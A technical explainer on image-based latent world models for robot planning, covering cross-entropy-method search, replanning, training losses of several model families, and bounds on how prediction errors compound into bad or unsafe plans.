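# World models learned from images, and how their errors affect the safety of planned actions

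## World models, planners and what counts as an error

A world model is a learned predictor of what an agent's actions will do to its surroundings. Given the present situation and a candidate action, it estimates the situation that follows, so a robot can compare many courses of action before it moves. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), recounts that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described an early control system with an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In 2018 he and David Ha revived the idea with neural networks and showed that an agent could train entirely inside its model's predictions. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) presented PlaNet, an agent that learned from images of simulated machines and chose each action by searching through predictions.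 *V-JEPA 2* (2025) applied the same approach to physical robot arms in two laboratories.

### State, images, goal and constraint

In a simple example, a small wheeled robot has to get through a doorway from one room to a spot in another, using images from a camera on the ceiling. The *state* is everything about this environment that affects what happens next, including the robot's position and speed, how slippery the floor is and how hot the motor has become. The *observation* is what the sensors deliver at one moment, here a camera image, and it covers only part of the state. A single image shows position but not speed, and no image from the ceiling shows the motor's temperature. Hafner and colleagues designed PlaNet to work with such partial observations. In one of their tasks, a cart can roll out of the camera's view, and the agent has to keep track of it anyway.

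An *action* is a command to the wheels. The *goal* is an image of the robot standing where it should end up. A *safety constraint* is a condition that must hold at every moment, such as "touch nobody" or "keep the motor below 80 degrees". The goal image shows only the end of the trip, so a robot can match it after breaking the constraint on the way. Formal treatments therefore separate the goal from the constraint. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the safety literature, gives each time step a reward for the task and a separate cost for safety.

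Camera images are unwieldy to predict pixel by pixel, so most of the systems discussed here compress them first. An *encoder* E turns an observation o into a *latent state* z, a list of numbers:

z = E(o)

LeWorldModel (LeWM for short), a model from 2026 that many later studies take as their test case, reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels, about 150,000 colour values, to 192 numbers. A *predictor* f then estimates the next latent state from the current one and an action:

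next z = f(z, a)

The encoder and predictor together make up the world model. Training adjusts the predictor, and often the encoder, using recordings of images and actions. Many predictors also take in a short history, because a single image doesn't show speed, which can be estimated from two or three successive images.

To look further ahead, the system feeds each prediction back in as the next input. From the current latent state z₀ and the actions a₀, a₁, a₂, it computes z₁ = f(z₀, a₀), then z₂ = f(z₁, a₁), then z₃ = f(z₂, a₂). This chain of predictions is called a *rollout*. The rollout uses no new camera images after the first step, so an error in z₁ carries into every later prediction.

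### One planning cycle

A *planner* searches for the actions whose rollout scores best. With a goal image, the usual score is a distance in latent space. The planner encodes the goal image as z_g = E(o_g) and sums the squared differences between its numbers and those of the rollout's last latent state. A small total means that the predicted ending resembles the goal. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) points out that only the latent distance determines how candidates rank in this set-up. A collision along the way therefore does not worsen a plan's score unless it changes the predicted ending or somebody adds a term for it.

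The most common search procedure is the *cross-entropy method* (CEM), which comes from Reuven Rubinstein's work in the 1990s. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) gives pseudocode for a version in which one cycle runs as follows.

1. Encode the current image and the goal image.
2. Draw a batch of action sequences at random from a bell curve, which has a mean and a spread for every action in the sequence.
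3. Roll out each sequence in the world model.
4. Compute the latent distance between the end of each rollout and the goal.
5. Keep the few sequences with the smallest distance and discard the rest.
6. Set the mean and spread to those of the survivors, and go back to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, the final mean is the plan.

The robot now faces the dividing wall, with the doorway ahead and to its left. A plan has four moves, each with its own heading, where 0° is straight ahead and positive angles point left. The planner starts with a mean heading of 0° and a spread of 40°, and draws six plans. The scores below are invented.

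| Plan | Heading of first move | Predicted ending | Latent distance to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −40° | far right, against the wall | 9.1 |
| B | −10° | against the wall | 7.4 |
| C | 5° | beside the door frame | 6.0 |
| D | 20° | in the doorway | 3.2 |
| E | 35° | just inside the second room | 1.4 |
| F | 70° | far left, against the wall | 8.3 |

Suppose the planner keeps the best two plans, D and E. Their first headings average 27.5°, and the spread shrinks from 40° to 7.5°. The planner recomputes the other three headings in the same way. The next six plans all point roughly at the doorway. The planner now compares how far each one gets into the second room, still without having moved the robot.

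The search narrows in the same way when the model's predictions are wrong. If the model had wrongly predicted that plan B passes through the wall and stops at the goal, B would have ranked first and E second. Their first headings average 12.5°, so the second round would have shifted away from the doorway and towards the wall. If plans close to B had kept scoring best, later rounds would have narrowed to them, and the robot would have driven into the wall. Researchers use the term *model exploitation* for choosing actions that score well because the model is wrong about them.

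Real searches are much larger. PlaNet looks 12 steps ahead, draws 1,000 sequences per round, keeps the best 100 and runs 10 rounds, which makes 10,000 rollouts for each action. It adds up predicted rewards instead of measuring the distance to a goal image, but the search is otherwise the same. When Hafner and colleagues skipped the refinement and just picked the best of 1,000 random sequences, performance was worse on all six of their tasks. Compression matters because it makes the search faster. In the *V-JEPA 2* experiments, a search with 800 samples and 10 rounds took 16 seconds per action on one graphics card. With Cosmos, a large video-generation model, a search with only 80 samples, also with 10 rounds, took four minutes.

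### Replanning

A robot that carries out all four moves of its plan with its camera off depends on the whole rollout being right. *Replanning*, also called model predictive control (MPC), avoids this. The robot executes only the first part of the plan, usually one action, then takes a new image and plans again. If the wheels slip on the first move and the robot ends up 20 centimetres short, the next image shows it there, and the next search starts from the true position. PlaNet replans at every step and resets its bell curve each time so that it does not get stuck on an earlier plan.

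Replanning probably accounts for much of the success on real hardware. In the reaching tests in *V-JEPA 2*, the arms moved closer to the target positions step by step and came within 4 centimetres of them. The researchers also limited each action to about 13 centimetres, because larger movements were relatively rare in the training data.

Replanning helps less with safety than with accuracy because it corrects the course only after an action, and each action still rests on a prediction. If a robot rolls over someone's foot on its first move, the next image will show the error too late to prevent it. Wang and colleagues add that replanning gives no protection when sensing, computing and motor delays together exceed the time left to intervene. A robot that needs 16 seconds of computing per action therefore cannot react to a person who walks into its path.

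### Three uses of a world model

Planning at run time is only one way to use a world model. Wang and colleagues distinguish it from two others.

A developer can use a world model's imagined rollouts to train a *policy*, a network that maps observations directly to actions without a search. The Dreamer family of agents, PlaNet's successors, train their policies on large numbers of these rollouts. A trained policy may no longer use the world model, but it can retain behaviours it learned from the model's errors.

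A developer can also use the world model to test a policy from another source, as in WorldGym. The policy outputs actions, the model predicts the results, and the developer counts how often the policy appears to succeed.

The same error does different damage depending on how the model is used. If a model wrongly predicts that the robot can drive through a wall, a planner that uses it sends the robot into the wall, and the camera records the failure at once. A policy trained in the model may learn to head for walls in general. If the model is also used to test that policy, the policy scores well, and nobody finds the problem until a real robot runs it.

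### Four things that can go wrong

"The model was wrong" can refer to at least four different events, and the literature does not always say which.

*Model error*, or prediction error, is the difference between what the world model predicts for an action and what happens when the robot executes it. In latent space, it is the distance between f(z, a) and the encoding of the image observed after the action.

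*Regret* measures planning error as how much worse the chosen plan turns out than the best available one. Let J(a) be how bad the true outcome of plan a is, for example the time the robot takes to arrive, or the full time limit if it never arrives. Then regret is J(chosen plan) − J(best plan).

*Task failure* means the robot does not reach the goal within the limit. A *safety violation* means the safety constraint does not hold at some moment.

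A bad prediction does not always lead to a bad plan, a bad plan to a failed task, or a failed task to harm. Suppose the model places the robot 20 centimetres too far left at the end of every plan but still ranks the plans in the right order. There is model error but no regret, because the planner still picks the best plan. If the planner instead picks a detour along the wall that takes nine moves instead of six, there is regret, but the robot can still complete its task if it arrives in time. If the robot halts in front of the wall until time runs out, having touched nothing, it fails its task without harming anyone.

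The later events can also happen without the earlier ones. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case in TwoRoom, a simple version of the doorway example. In this benchmark, a dot in a top-down picture has to move from one room to another. LeWM with CEM reached 91% of goals 25 steps away, but only 27% of those 75 steps away. In every failed run that the paper examines, the dot got stuck far from the goal.

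To test whether prediction errors were to blame, You and colleagues replaced the learned predictor with the simulator itself, which computed exactly where each candidate plan would end. Success at the farthest goals was 19% with exact predictions and 24% with the learned predictor, on the same 100 pairs of start and goal. The fault was in the score, which relied on latent distance. This matched the real walking distance well near the goal but not farther out, so some patches of floor looked close to the goal when they were not. When the researchers switched to a score that measures distance through a network of neighbouring training images, success rose to 94% with the learned predictor and 100% with exact predictions. The exact-prediction test was small, with one random seed for the planner, but the 81-point gap between the two scores is too large to depend on that. On two tasks that involve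 pushing or lifting objects, exact predictions raised success by 7 to 24 points under the better score, so model error matters there, although it is not the only source of bad plans.

An independent reproduction of LeWM on the same benchmark gives further evidence that prediction accuracy and planning success are only loosely linked. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) compared three trained versions of the model whose one-step prediction errors differed by a factor of seven. For nearby goals, the more accurate version planned better. For distant goals, the least accurate version planned best by a wide margin, and the other two ended up farther from the goal than random actions would have taken them. Singh trained with a single seed, so the result doesn't show that inaccuracy helps, but it is good evidence that one-step accuracy cannot stand in for planning success.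 Success rates also depend on how the experimenter constructs the goal. On fifty identical episodes, with the same model and planner, changing that construction took the rate from 84% to 8%.

The remaining gap, between task failure and safety violation, matters most for harm. The robot could take the fastest route through the doorway, clip the ankle of someone standing there, and still arrive on time. If J counts only time, regret is zero and the task counts as a success.

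It is not rare for a robot to complete its task but break a safety limit along the way, though the rate depends on what counts as a violation. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed simulated robot runs against limits on contact force, tilting a held object, shifting objects that were not part of the task, and several others. Depending on the policy, 38% to 56% of the successful kitchen runs broke at least one limit. On tabletop tasks, fifteen policies with success rates above 90% still had violations in 18% to 28% of their runs. These are not injury rates, because some of the limits are strict (moving an unrelated object by more than 5 millimetres counts) and the simulated scenes contain no people. The policies also map images and instructions directly to actions, without planning in a world model, so the percentages may not apply to robots that plan with one. For those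 robots too, a success check made only at the end of a run misses whatever happened earlier.

One remedy is a *safety filter*, which checks an action the planner proposes and either passes it to the motors or replaces it with a backup action such as braking.

Most studies of world-model planners measure task failure. Singh reports success rates, as do You and colleagues. *V-JEPA 2* reports that its physical arms succeeded in 65% of attempts to grasp a cup and 25% of attempts to grasp a box, averaged over two laboratories with ten trials per task in each. A gripper that closes on air and one that knocks the box off the table would both count as a failed grasp, so a failure rate, whether high or low, is weak evidence of how safe a planner is. Even the survey by Wang and colleagues, which grades evidence by how close it comes to real harm, puts task completion and collisions on the same level,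 as "behavior-level evidence".

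## How latent world models are trained from images

A latent state of 192 numbers can't hold everything in an image of 150,000 colour values. Which details it holds depends on the *loss*, a measure of error that training reduces by adjusting the weights of the encoder and the predictor. If a detail has no effect on the loss, training does not make the encoder keep it, even if it is important to the safety of people near the robot. The main families of world model differ in what their loss compares each prediction with.

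| Family | Target of the prediction | Representative systems |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | the image itself, and the reward | PlaNet, Dreamer |
| Reward and value | present and future reward | MuZero, TD-MPC2 |
| Frozen features | the next image as a ready-made encoder describes it | DINO-WM |
| Joint embedding | the next image as a still-learning encoder describes it | LeWorldModel, V-JEPA 2 |
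| Video generation | the next frame, recovered from noise | Dreamer 4, Cosmos |

### Reconstructing the image

PlaNet introduced the design from which the Dreamer agents descend, the *recurrent state-space model*. Its latent state has two parts, h and z, and four learned functions connect them to each other and to images and rewards:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
zₜ ~ p(zₜ | hₜ)
oₜ ~ p(oₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
rₜ ~ p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

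The first line computes h, 200 numbers that a recurrent network carries from step to step as a memory. This computation involves no randomness, so h can preserve a fact for many steps, such as where the cart was when it rolled out of view. The second line draws z, another 30 numbers, from a bell curve whose mean and spread the network computes from h. (The sign ~ means "drawn at random from".) The last two lines are decoders, which turn the latent state into an image and a reward.

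The model includes a random part, z, because one view of a scene usually fits several futures. In the doorway example, the ceiling camera can't show that a patch of floor is slippery, so the same command may carry the robot 20 centimetres or 40. With z, a rollout can end in either place. In the PlaNet paper, Hafner and colleagues removed each part in turn. The agent did worse without h and did not learn at all without z. They suggest that the noise may also give plans a safety margin, and they warn that a planner can easily exploit inaccuracies in a purely deterministic model.

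In a rollout, the model has to produce z before any image arrives. During training the image is available, so an encoder q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ) can estimate z with the image in view. Training then raises this sum over all steps of a recording:

Σₜ ( 𝔼[ ln p(oₜ | hₜ, zₜ) ] − 𝔼[ KL( q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ) ] )

Here 𝔼 is the average over draws from the encoder. The sum is a *variational bound*, which never exceeds the log-probability that the model assigns to the recorded images given the recorded actions. That log-probability is too hard to compute directly. The loss is the negative of the bound, and the reward adds a term of the same form as the image term.

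The image term, ln p(oₜ | hₜ, zₜ), measures how well the model reconstructs the image. The system draws zₜ from the encoder, decodes it together with hₜ, and computes the log probability of the real image under the decoder's output. PlaNet's decoder outputs a normal distribution of fixed width for every pixel, so maximizing this term amounts to minimizing the squared difference between decoded and real pixels. Training therefore favors latent states that preserve whatever covers many pixels, such as a large patch of carpet, over a small object lying on it.

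The KL term is a *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they agree. Here it compares the distribution of z estimated with the image to the one predicted without it. Reducing the divergence trains the predictor to predict what the image will show, and discourages the encoder from storing information that could not have been predicted. PlaNet does not penalise divergences below a small threshold, so the encoder can always store some information that was not predicted.

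The planner uses only h, z and the predicted rewards, not the image decoder. After 1,000 training episodes, PlaNet scored 821 on the cart task, slightly below the 850 that the same planner scored with the true simulator in place of the learned model. The gap was larger on a task where contact matters, spinning an object with a finger, with scores of 700 and 825.

Dreamer uses this kind of world model to train a policy. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presented its third version, the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human recordings. When the researchers stopped either the reward signal or the reconstruction signal from shaping the latent state, the agent turned out to depend mostly on reconstruction. The latent state therefore mostly summarizes what the screen shows, whether or not it matters to the task. In 2025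 the Dreamer series moved to a video generator, discussed below.

### Predicting only reward and value

A planner that maximises reward doesn't need to know what the carpet looks like. DeepMind's MuZero, as Zidan and colleagues recount, reached superhuman performance in several domains without being given their rules, using a model that predicts only quantities relevant to planning. The main ones are the reward and the *value*, which is the total reward to expect from a state onwards. In simplified form, the loss adds up the errors in both over several steps k of a rollout:

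L = Σₖ [ (predicted rewardₖ − rewardₖ)² + (predicted valueₖ − valueₖ)² ]

MuZero adds a loss term for the moves its search chose. TD-MPC2, a later system for continuous control, adds one that pulls each predicted latent state towards the encoding of the observation that followed.

The reward and value terms let the encoder give the same latent state to any two situations that call for the same actions and lead to the same rewards. This saves capacity when, for example, two rooms differ only in their wallpaper. But the encoder can also give a room with a person in it the same latent state as an empty one if the reward doesn't depend on the person, so the model may leave out anything the designer forgot to include in the reward.

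This family has performed poorly when trained on fixed recordings and given goal images. In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained several world models on recorded data without rewards and then planned towards goal images. TD-MPC2 failed every trial on four tasks, which the researchers attribute to the missing reward signal. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, an open-source test platform, report success rates of 12% on Push-T, where a disk has to push a T-shaped block into a given pose, and 4% on a task with a robot arm and a cube. They conjecture that the planner picked actions unlike those in the recordings, which led to wrong predictions. TD-MPC2 was built for agents that earn rewards and keep collecting data as they act, so both tests provide little evidence of how well it works in that setting.

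### Predicting the features of a frozen encoder

DINO-WM takes its encoder ready-made. DINOv2, which Meta trained without labels on about 142 million images, turns each camera image into features, and DINO-WM trains only a predictor on top:

L = ‖ f(zₜ₋ₕ … zₜ, aₜ₋ₕ … aₜ) − E(oₜ₊₁) ‖²

The predictor receives a short history of encoded images and actions, and the loss is the squared distance between its output and the features of the next image. The encoder E stays fixed during this training, so the latent state keeps only the information that DINOv2 learned to encode from images in general. That may include details no task designer thought of, but training on more robot data cannot restore a detail that is missing from the features.

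DINOv2 produces one feature vector for each small patch of the image and a single summary vector for the whole image. Zhou and colleagues reached 90% success on Push-T with the patch vectors and 44% with the summary vector, but found no real difference in a simple maze. Even with only 50 trials per task, a gap of 46 points is too large to be chance. It suggests that the summary vector loses much of the detail about where things are.

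DreamerV3, trained without rewards on the same recordings, matched DINO-WM in the maze and in a two-room task with a wall, but had a success rate of only 30% on Push-T. DINO-WM still succeeded 82% of the time when the wall and door were in positions absent from its training data, but only 34% of the time with new block shapes. The predictor's training data included only four shapes, and a good encoder doesn't show how an unfamiliar shape will turn when pushed.

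### Learning the encoder and predictor together

A *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, also predicts the encoding of the next image, but it trains the encoder itself by this kind of prediction. The computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed the idea in 2022. Its basic loss looks almost the same as DINO-WM's:

L = ‖ f(zₜ, aₜ) − E(oₜ₊₁) ‖²

Training can now change E, which makes a trivial solution possible. Suppose the encoder turns every image into the same list of numbers c, and the predictor always outputs c. Then both sides of the subtraction equal c and the loss is zero, the lowest possible value. Researchers call this *collapse*. The model makes no prediction errors but has learned nothing. If a planner used this model, every plan would end at distance zero from the goal, so the planner could not choose between the doorway and the wall.

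The families described so far avoid this in different ways. PlaNet needs different latent states for different images because its decoder rebuilds the images from them. MuZero predicts rewards, so it needs different latent states at least for situations that lead to different rewards. DINO-WM's targets stay fixed because they come from a frozen encoder. A JEPA without rewards or a frozen encoder needs another way to avoid the problem.

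One approach is to add loss terms that keep the latent states spread out. PLDM, an earlier JEPA for planning, uses a loss with seven terms. The first is the prediction error. Two more penalize latent numbers that vary too little across a batch of images and latent numbers that duplicate each other, and another two apply similar penalties across time. The last two penalize abrupt changes between successive states and errors in predicting the action that links two states. This leaves six weights to tune. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) searched 256 settings for their comparison in *LeWorldModel*. The best setting gave two of the terms a weight of zero, so PLDM probably doesn't need all seven.

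LeWM, from the same group, gets by with two:

L = ‖ f(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁ ‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

Z is a batch of latent states, λ is a weight that the researchers set to 0.1, and SIGReg is a penalty on batches that don't look like a round, multidimensional bell curve. Testing this directly in 192 dimensions is hard, so SIGReg picks 1,024 random directions and projects the batch onto each one, which leaves a plain list of numbers h₁ … h_N per direction. It then compares every list with the standard bell curve through the *characteristic function*, a way of describing a distribution by its average waves:

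T = ∫ w(t) · | (1/N) Σₙ e^(i·t·hₙ) − e^(−t²/2) |² dt

The first expression inside the bars describes the list, the second describes the bell curve, and w(t) is a weighting. SIGReg is the average of T over all the directions. The Cramér–Wold theorem guarantees that if the projections match in every direction, the whole distribution matches.

The formula shows why collapse is no longer worthwhile. If all latent states are identical, every hₙ equals the same number c, and the average wave is e^(i·t·c), which has size 1 for every t. The bell curve's term shrinks towards zero as t grows, so the two differ whatever the value of c. A constant encoder therefore avoids prediction error but is always penalized. The theorem covers only the ideal case of unlimited directions. The practical evidence is that LeWM's training curves on Push-T fell smoothly, while several of PLDM's were noisy.

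SIGReg controls how the latent states are spread, but not what they describe. This seems to cause trouble in very simple worlds. In TwoRoom, two numbers are enough to give the dot's position, yet the penalty pushes the latent values to vary in 192 dimensions. Maes and colleagues suggest this may be why LeWM planned worse there than PLDM and DINO-WM. LeWM's latent state still contained the position, because a linear formula recovered it as well from that state as from PLDM's. This agrees with the finding by You and colleagues that the trouble in TwoRoom came from using latent distance as the score.

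LeWM is very small by current standards, with 15 million parameters, and trains on one graphics card in a few hours. It encodes an image into about 200 times fewer tokens than DINO-WM and plans up to 48 times faster, in under a second. The *stable-worldmodel* platform allows a comparison of all the models with the same recordings and planning settings. The last row is a policy that imitates the recorded actions.

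| System | Encoder | Success on Push-T | Success on cube task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | learned with the predictor | 94% | 72% |
| PLDM | learned with the predictor | 78% | 62% |
| DINO-WM | frozen DINOv2 | 92% | 86% |
| Imitation policy | frozen DINOv2 | 75% | 84% |

The small model does as well as the one with a large pretrained encoder on simple two-dimensional images, but it does worse on the three-dimensional cube task, where even plain imitation learning beats it. Maes and colleagues suspect that the cube task's richer images make it harder to train an encoder from scratch.

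*V-JEPA 2* combines joint-embedding training with a frozen encoder, in two stages. In the first, Meta's researchers trained an encoder of up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, with no actions. They hid parts of each clip and had a predictor fill in the encodings of the hidden parts. To prevent collapse, they computed the targets with a second encoder, whose weights are a slow running average of the first one's, and used a *stop-gradient*, which prevents training from adjusting the targets to suit the predictions. A constant encoder would still have a loss of zero, but training doesn't reach that solution in practice. Maes and colleagues note that the theory behind this remains limited, because the procedure doesn't in general minimise any well-defined quantity.

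In the second stage, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on 62 hours of recordings from remote-controlled robot arms. This makes the part that learns about actions closer to DINO-WM than to LeWM. V-JEPA 2-AC's latent state is also much larger. It has about 360,000 numbers per image, more than the image has colour values, so its advantage over the raw image comes from how the encoder organises the information.

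The family's best result on physical robots so far comes from *V-JEPA 2*, which reports that its model, given two intermediate goal images, picked up a cup and placed it elsewhere in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. The laboratories were not included in the training data. Octo, a policy trained by imitation, succeeded in 15% and 10% of trials. The exact rates are uncertain because there were so few trials, but V-JEPA 2's model clearly did better than Octo on both tasks.

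### Generating video

A predictor trained with squared error does poorly when several outcomes are possible, because the guess that minimizes its expected error is their average. If a door may swing left or right, the predictor's best guess is a blend of the two, which never happens. Video generators avoid this by learning to turn random noise into one plausible frame, and different noise can produce a different outcome.

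Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe a recent example, Dreamer 4. They first train a compressor by reconstruction: it hides up to 90% of the patches of an image and learns to restore the whole. Then they freeze it and train a second network on the compressed frames. To make a training case, they mix a frame's latent state z with noise,

z̃ = (1 − τ) · noise + τ · z

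where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean). The network receives z̃, the earlier frames and the actions, and has to recover z. In its simplest form the loss is

L = (0.9τ + 0.1) · ‖ predicted z − z ‖²

The loss gives nearly clean frames more weight because the model can learn little beyond the average from pure noise. To generate a frame, the model starts with noise and removes it in steps. Typical generators take 64 or more steps, which is too slow for interactive use. Dreamer 4 takes four because an extra loss term trains the model so that one large step ends where two half-sized steps would. Cutting an ordinary generator from 64 steps to four raised a standard measure of video error from 306 to 875. Adding the extra term lowered it to 329, and further changes lowered it to 57.

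Dreamer 4 has two billion parameters and was trained on 2,541 hours of Minecraft video with the players' mouse and keyboard inputs. To test the model, a human player tried to carry out 16 tasks inside its predictions, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model. The model runs at 21 frames per second on one graphics card, but its predictions draw on only the last 9.6 seconds. A policy trained entirely in the model's rollouts then played the real game. It crafted a stone pickaxe in over 90% of hour-long episodes and an iron one in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. No earlier agent trained purely on recordings had found any diamonds.

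None of these figures comes from a planner that searches over actions. The best evidence on such planners in this family is the test of Cosmos in *V-JEPA 2*. The paper adapted this video generator, which has seven billion parameters and was trained on 20 million hours of video, to the same robot recordings as V-JEPA 2-AC. Cosmos guided the arm to a target position in 80% of trials, but it never grasped the cup or completed a pick-and-place task. Because generating video is slow, it considered only a tenth as many candidate actions per round as V-JEPA 2-AC. The comparison therefore reflects speed as well as accuracy, and is weaker evidence of how well a faster generator would plan.

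### Training on true inputs, planning on predicted ones

Most of these predictors learn by *teacher forcing*: at every step of training, the input is the encoding of a real image. A rollout provides a real image only at the start. For the second step of a rollout, the two cases look like this:

in training: f( E(o₁), a₁ )
in a rollout: f( f(E(o₀), a₀), a₁ )

The inner prediction in the rollout is never quite right. It may even be a list of numbers that no real image would produce, such as a robot slightly smeared across two positions. Training never showed the predictor such an input, so nothing in the loss controls what it does with one. A model can have a very small one-step error on real inputs and still go astray after a few steps of its own. (How fast such errors can grow is a matter for the theory in the next section.)

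A model that predicted each single step perfectly would also predict many steps perfectly. But in the PlaNet paper, Hafner and colleagues point out that a model of limited capacity has to compromise, and that the model that is best at predicting one step ahead is generally not the best at predicting many. They devised a multi-step loss, *latent overshooting*, which rolls the model forward over every distance up to a limit D and penalises each prediction's divergence from the encoder's estimate. This loss improved several model designs, but their final agent did not need it.

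V-JEPA 2-AC uses a shorter version. Its loss adds a two-step rollout to the one-step error:

L = (one-step error, averaged over a clip) + | f( f(z₁, a₁), a₂ ) − z₃ |

The bars stand for the sum of absolute differences, and each f also receives the arm's own position. The model is thus trained on its own outputs, but for only one step. The robot trials hardly test whether that is enough. In the comparison with Cosmos, both models planned a single step ahead, so the search never fed a prediction back into either model.

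Dreamer 4 addresses the mismatch with noise. During training, each frame in the history gets its own random amount of noise, so the network learns to handle imperfect inputs. When the model runs, it adds a little noise to its own past frames, which masks small flaws in them. The network also predicts clean frames instead of the more common target, the direction from noise to frame, because Hafner and colleagues found that predicting the direction leaves subtle errors that build up over long videos.

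LeWM has no such remedy. It is trained only on single predictions from real images, each spanning five actions. *Supervise What Decides Success* describes the standard planning set-up, in which the predictor runs five times in a row and the robot executes all 25 actions before using a new image. Four of the five predictions in every rollout therefore start from the model's own previous prediction, a kind of input it never received in training.

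### What the recordings contain and lack

A planner also queries the model about actions and places that may be missing from the data, and multi-step training can't make up for missing data. Which actions and places are missing depends on who or what produced the recordings.

PlaNet starts with five episodes of random actions. After every 100 training updates, it adds an episode in which the planner acts using the partly trained model. When Hafner and colleagues instead collected random actions throughout, the agent did worse on all six tasks. On three of them, including the cart and a walking figure, it needed data collected by planning to succeed. Random movements seldom make a figure stand up, so recordings of them contain almost nothing about walking. Collecting data by planning also helps correct the model, because if the planner picks an action due to a model error, the result goes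 into the next round of training.

The drawback of collecting data during training is that a partly trained model has to act. This is harmless in a simulator, but Hafner and colleagues note in the Dreamer 4 paper that it is often unsafe on a physical robot. DINO-WM, LeWM, V-JEPA 2-AC and Dreamer 4 all learn from fixed recordings instead, so their planning mistakes are never added to the training data.

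Many of these recordings are demonstrations. LeWM's Push-T data consist of 20,000 expert episodes. Its 10,000 TwoRoom episodes come from a simple script that steers the dot, with some noise, straight to the door and then straight to the target. This route should rarely press the dot against the wall, so the model probably sees few examples of what happens when it does. A planner needs that information to reject a path through the wall.

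Training on successful demonstrations can also bias a model towards predicting success. Half of the data used to fine-tune the Dreamer 4 agent consisted of sequences in which the player accomplished one of the tasks. The researchers did not train the video predictions on these sequences, "to avoid optimistic generations". They also prevented the task's name from influencing the predicted frames, so that only actions could. The large version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model, has a related fault. After a player placed a few blocks, it filled in large structures that the player never built. It had apparently learned what players usually do next and predicted that regardless of the actions it received.

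The robot recordings used to train V-JEPA 2-AC are more varied because they include both failed and successful attempts. They are also short, typically three or four seconds, and the camera often doesn't show the base of the robot. When it doesn't, the model has to infer which direction is "forward". The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

Video without recorded actions is far more plentiful, and Dreamer 4 provides the clearest measurement of how useful it is. Hafner and colleagues trained on all 2,541 hours of video but supplied the actions for only part of them. With 100 hours of actions, the model achieved 85% of the gain in image accuracy that came from using all the actions, and all of the gain on a second measure of image similarity. Actions recorded in one region of the game also carried over to two others that look quite different,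 with 76% and 80% of the gain. A small amount of robot data might therefore improve a model substantially. However, these scores average over whole images and come from actions that people chose while playing. The cross-entropy method starts each search with random action sequences, many of which no player or demonstrator would produce.

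## Theory: how prediction errors become bad plans

A world model predicts the outcome of any action, even one that appears in no recording, and such predictions can be wrong. Researchers have proved several guaranteed limits, called *bounds*, on how much these errors can worsen a plan. Each bound holds only under certain assumptions, and a planner that searches through a neural network's predictions violates some of those assumptions.

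### Errors that grow along a rollout

Let e be the largest error that the predictor makes in one step from a real latent state. Anything the images don't show, such as a slippery floor, adds to e. Let dₜ be the distance between the predicted and true latent states after t steps. The rollout starts from a real image, so d₀ = 0. The predictor makes a new error of up to e at each step, and after the first step it also starts from a slightly wrong latent state.

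How much the wrong starting place matters depends on the predictor's *sensitivity* L, which mathematicians call its Lipschitz constant. If two latent states are a distance d apart and the robot takes the same action in both, the predicted next states are at most L·d apart. Therefore

dₜ₊₁ ≤ L·dₜ + e

This gives d₁ ≤ e, then d₂ ≤ Le + e, then d₃ ≤ L²e + Le + e. After H steps,

d_H ≤ e(1 + L + … + L^(H−1)) = e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

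When L is exactly 1, the sum is simply H·e.

| Sensitivity L | Bound after 5 steps | Bound after 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.4e | 5.0e |
| 1 | 5e | 25e |
| 1.2 | 7.4e | 472e |
| 2 | 31e | 34 million e |

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of the bound for stochastic environments. If the one-step error stays below e for every state and action, the bound can use the sensitivity of either the model or the real environment, whichever is smaller. They also showed that the bound is exact for some simple systems, so it cannot be tightened without further assumptions.

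A sensitivity above 1 is normal near obstacles. Asadi and colleagues give an example in which two robots in neighbouring grid cells both try to move up and a wall stops one of them. The distance between them can grow from one cell to two, so the sensitivity L is 2. The bound after 25 steps is then too large to be useful, because it assumes that the robot is at the edge of a wall at every step. On most trips that happens only once or twice, and the real error grows far less.

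H is the number of calls to the predictor, not the number of actions. LeWM predicts the outcome of 25 actions in five calls, but e and L tend to be larger for each call.

### The simulation lemma

The distance between latent states does not directly measure lost reward. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) related model error to reward for environments with a finite number of states. Their *simulation lemma* guarantees that every policy earns nearly the same total reward in the model as in reality if every transition probability and average reward in the model is accurate enough. For the two totals to differ by at most ε, the required accuracy is on the order of (ε/(N·T·G))², where N is the number of states, T the number of steps and G the largest possible total.

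Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the form that most later work uses. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead counts only γᵗ as much as an immediate one, where γ is the *discount factor*. Then

|true value − value in the model| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γ·ε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

Here ε_R is the largest error in any reward. For each state, the absolute differences between the true and modelled probabilities of all possible next states add up to a total error, and ε_T is the largest such total. 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that count, for example 100 when γ is 0.99. It is squared in the last term because the model can mispredict a transition at any of those steps, and each mistake can affect all the remaining reward.

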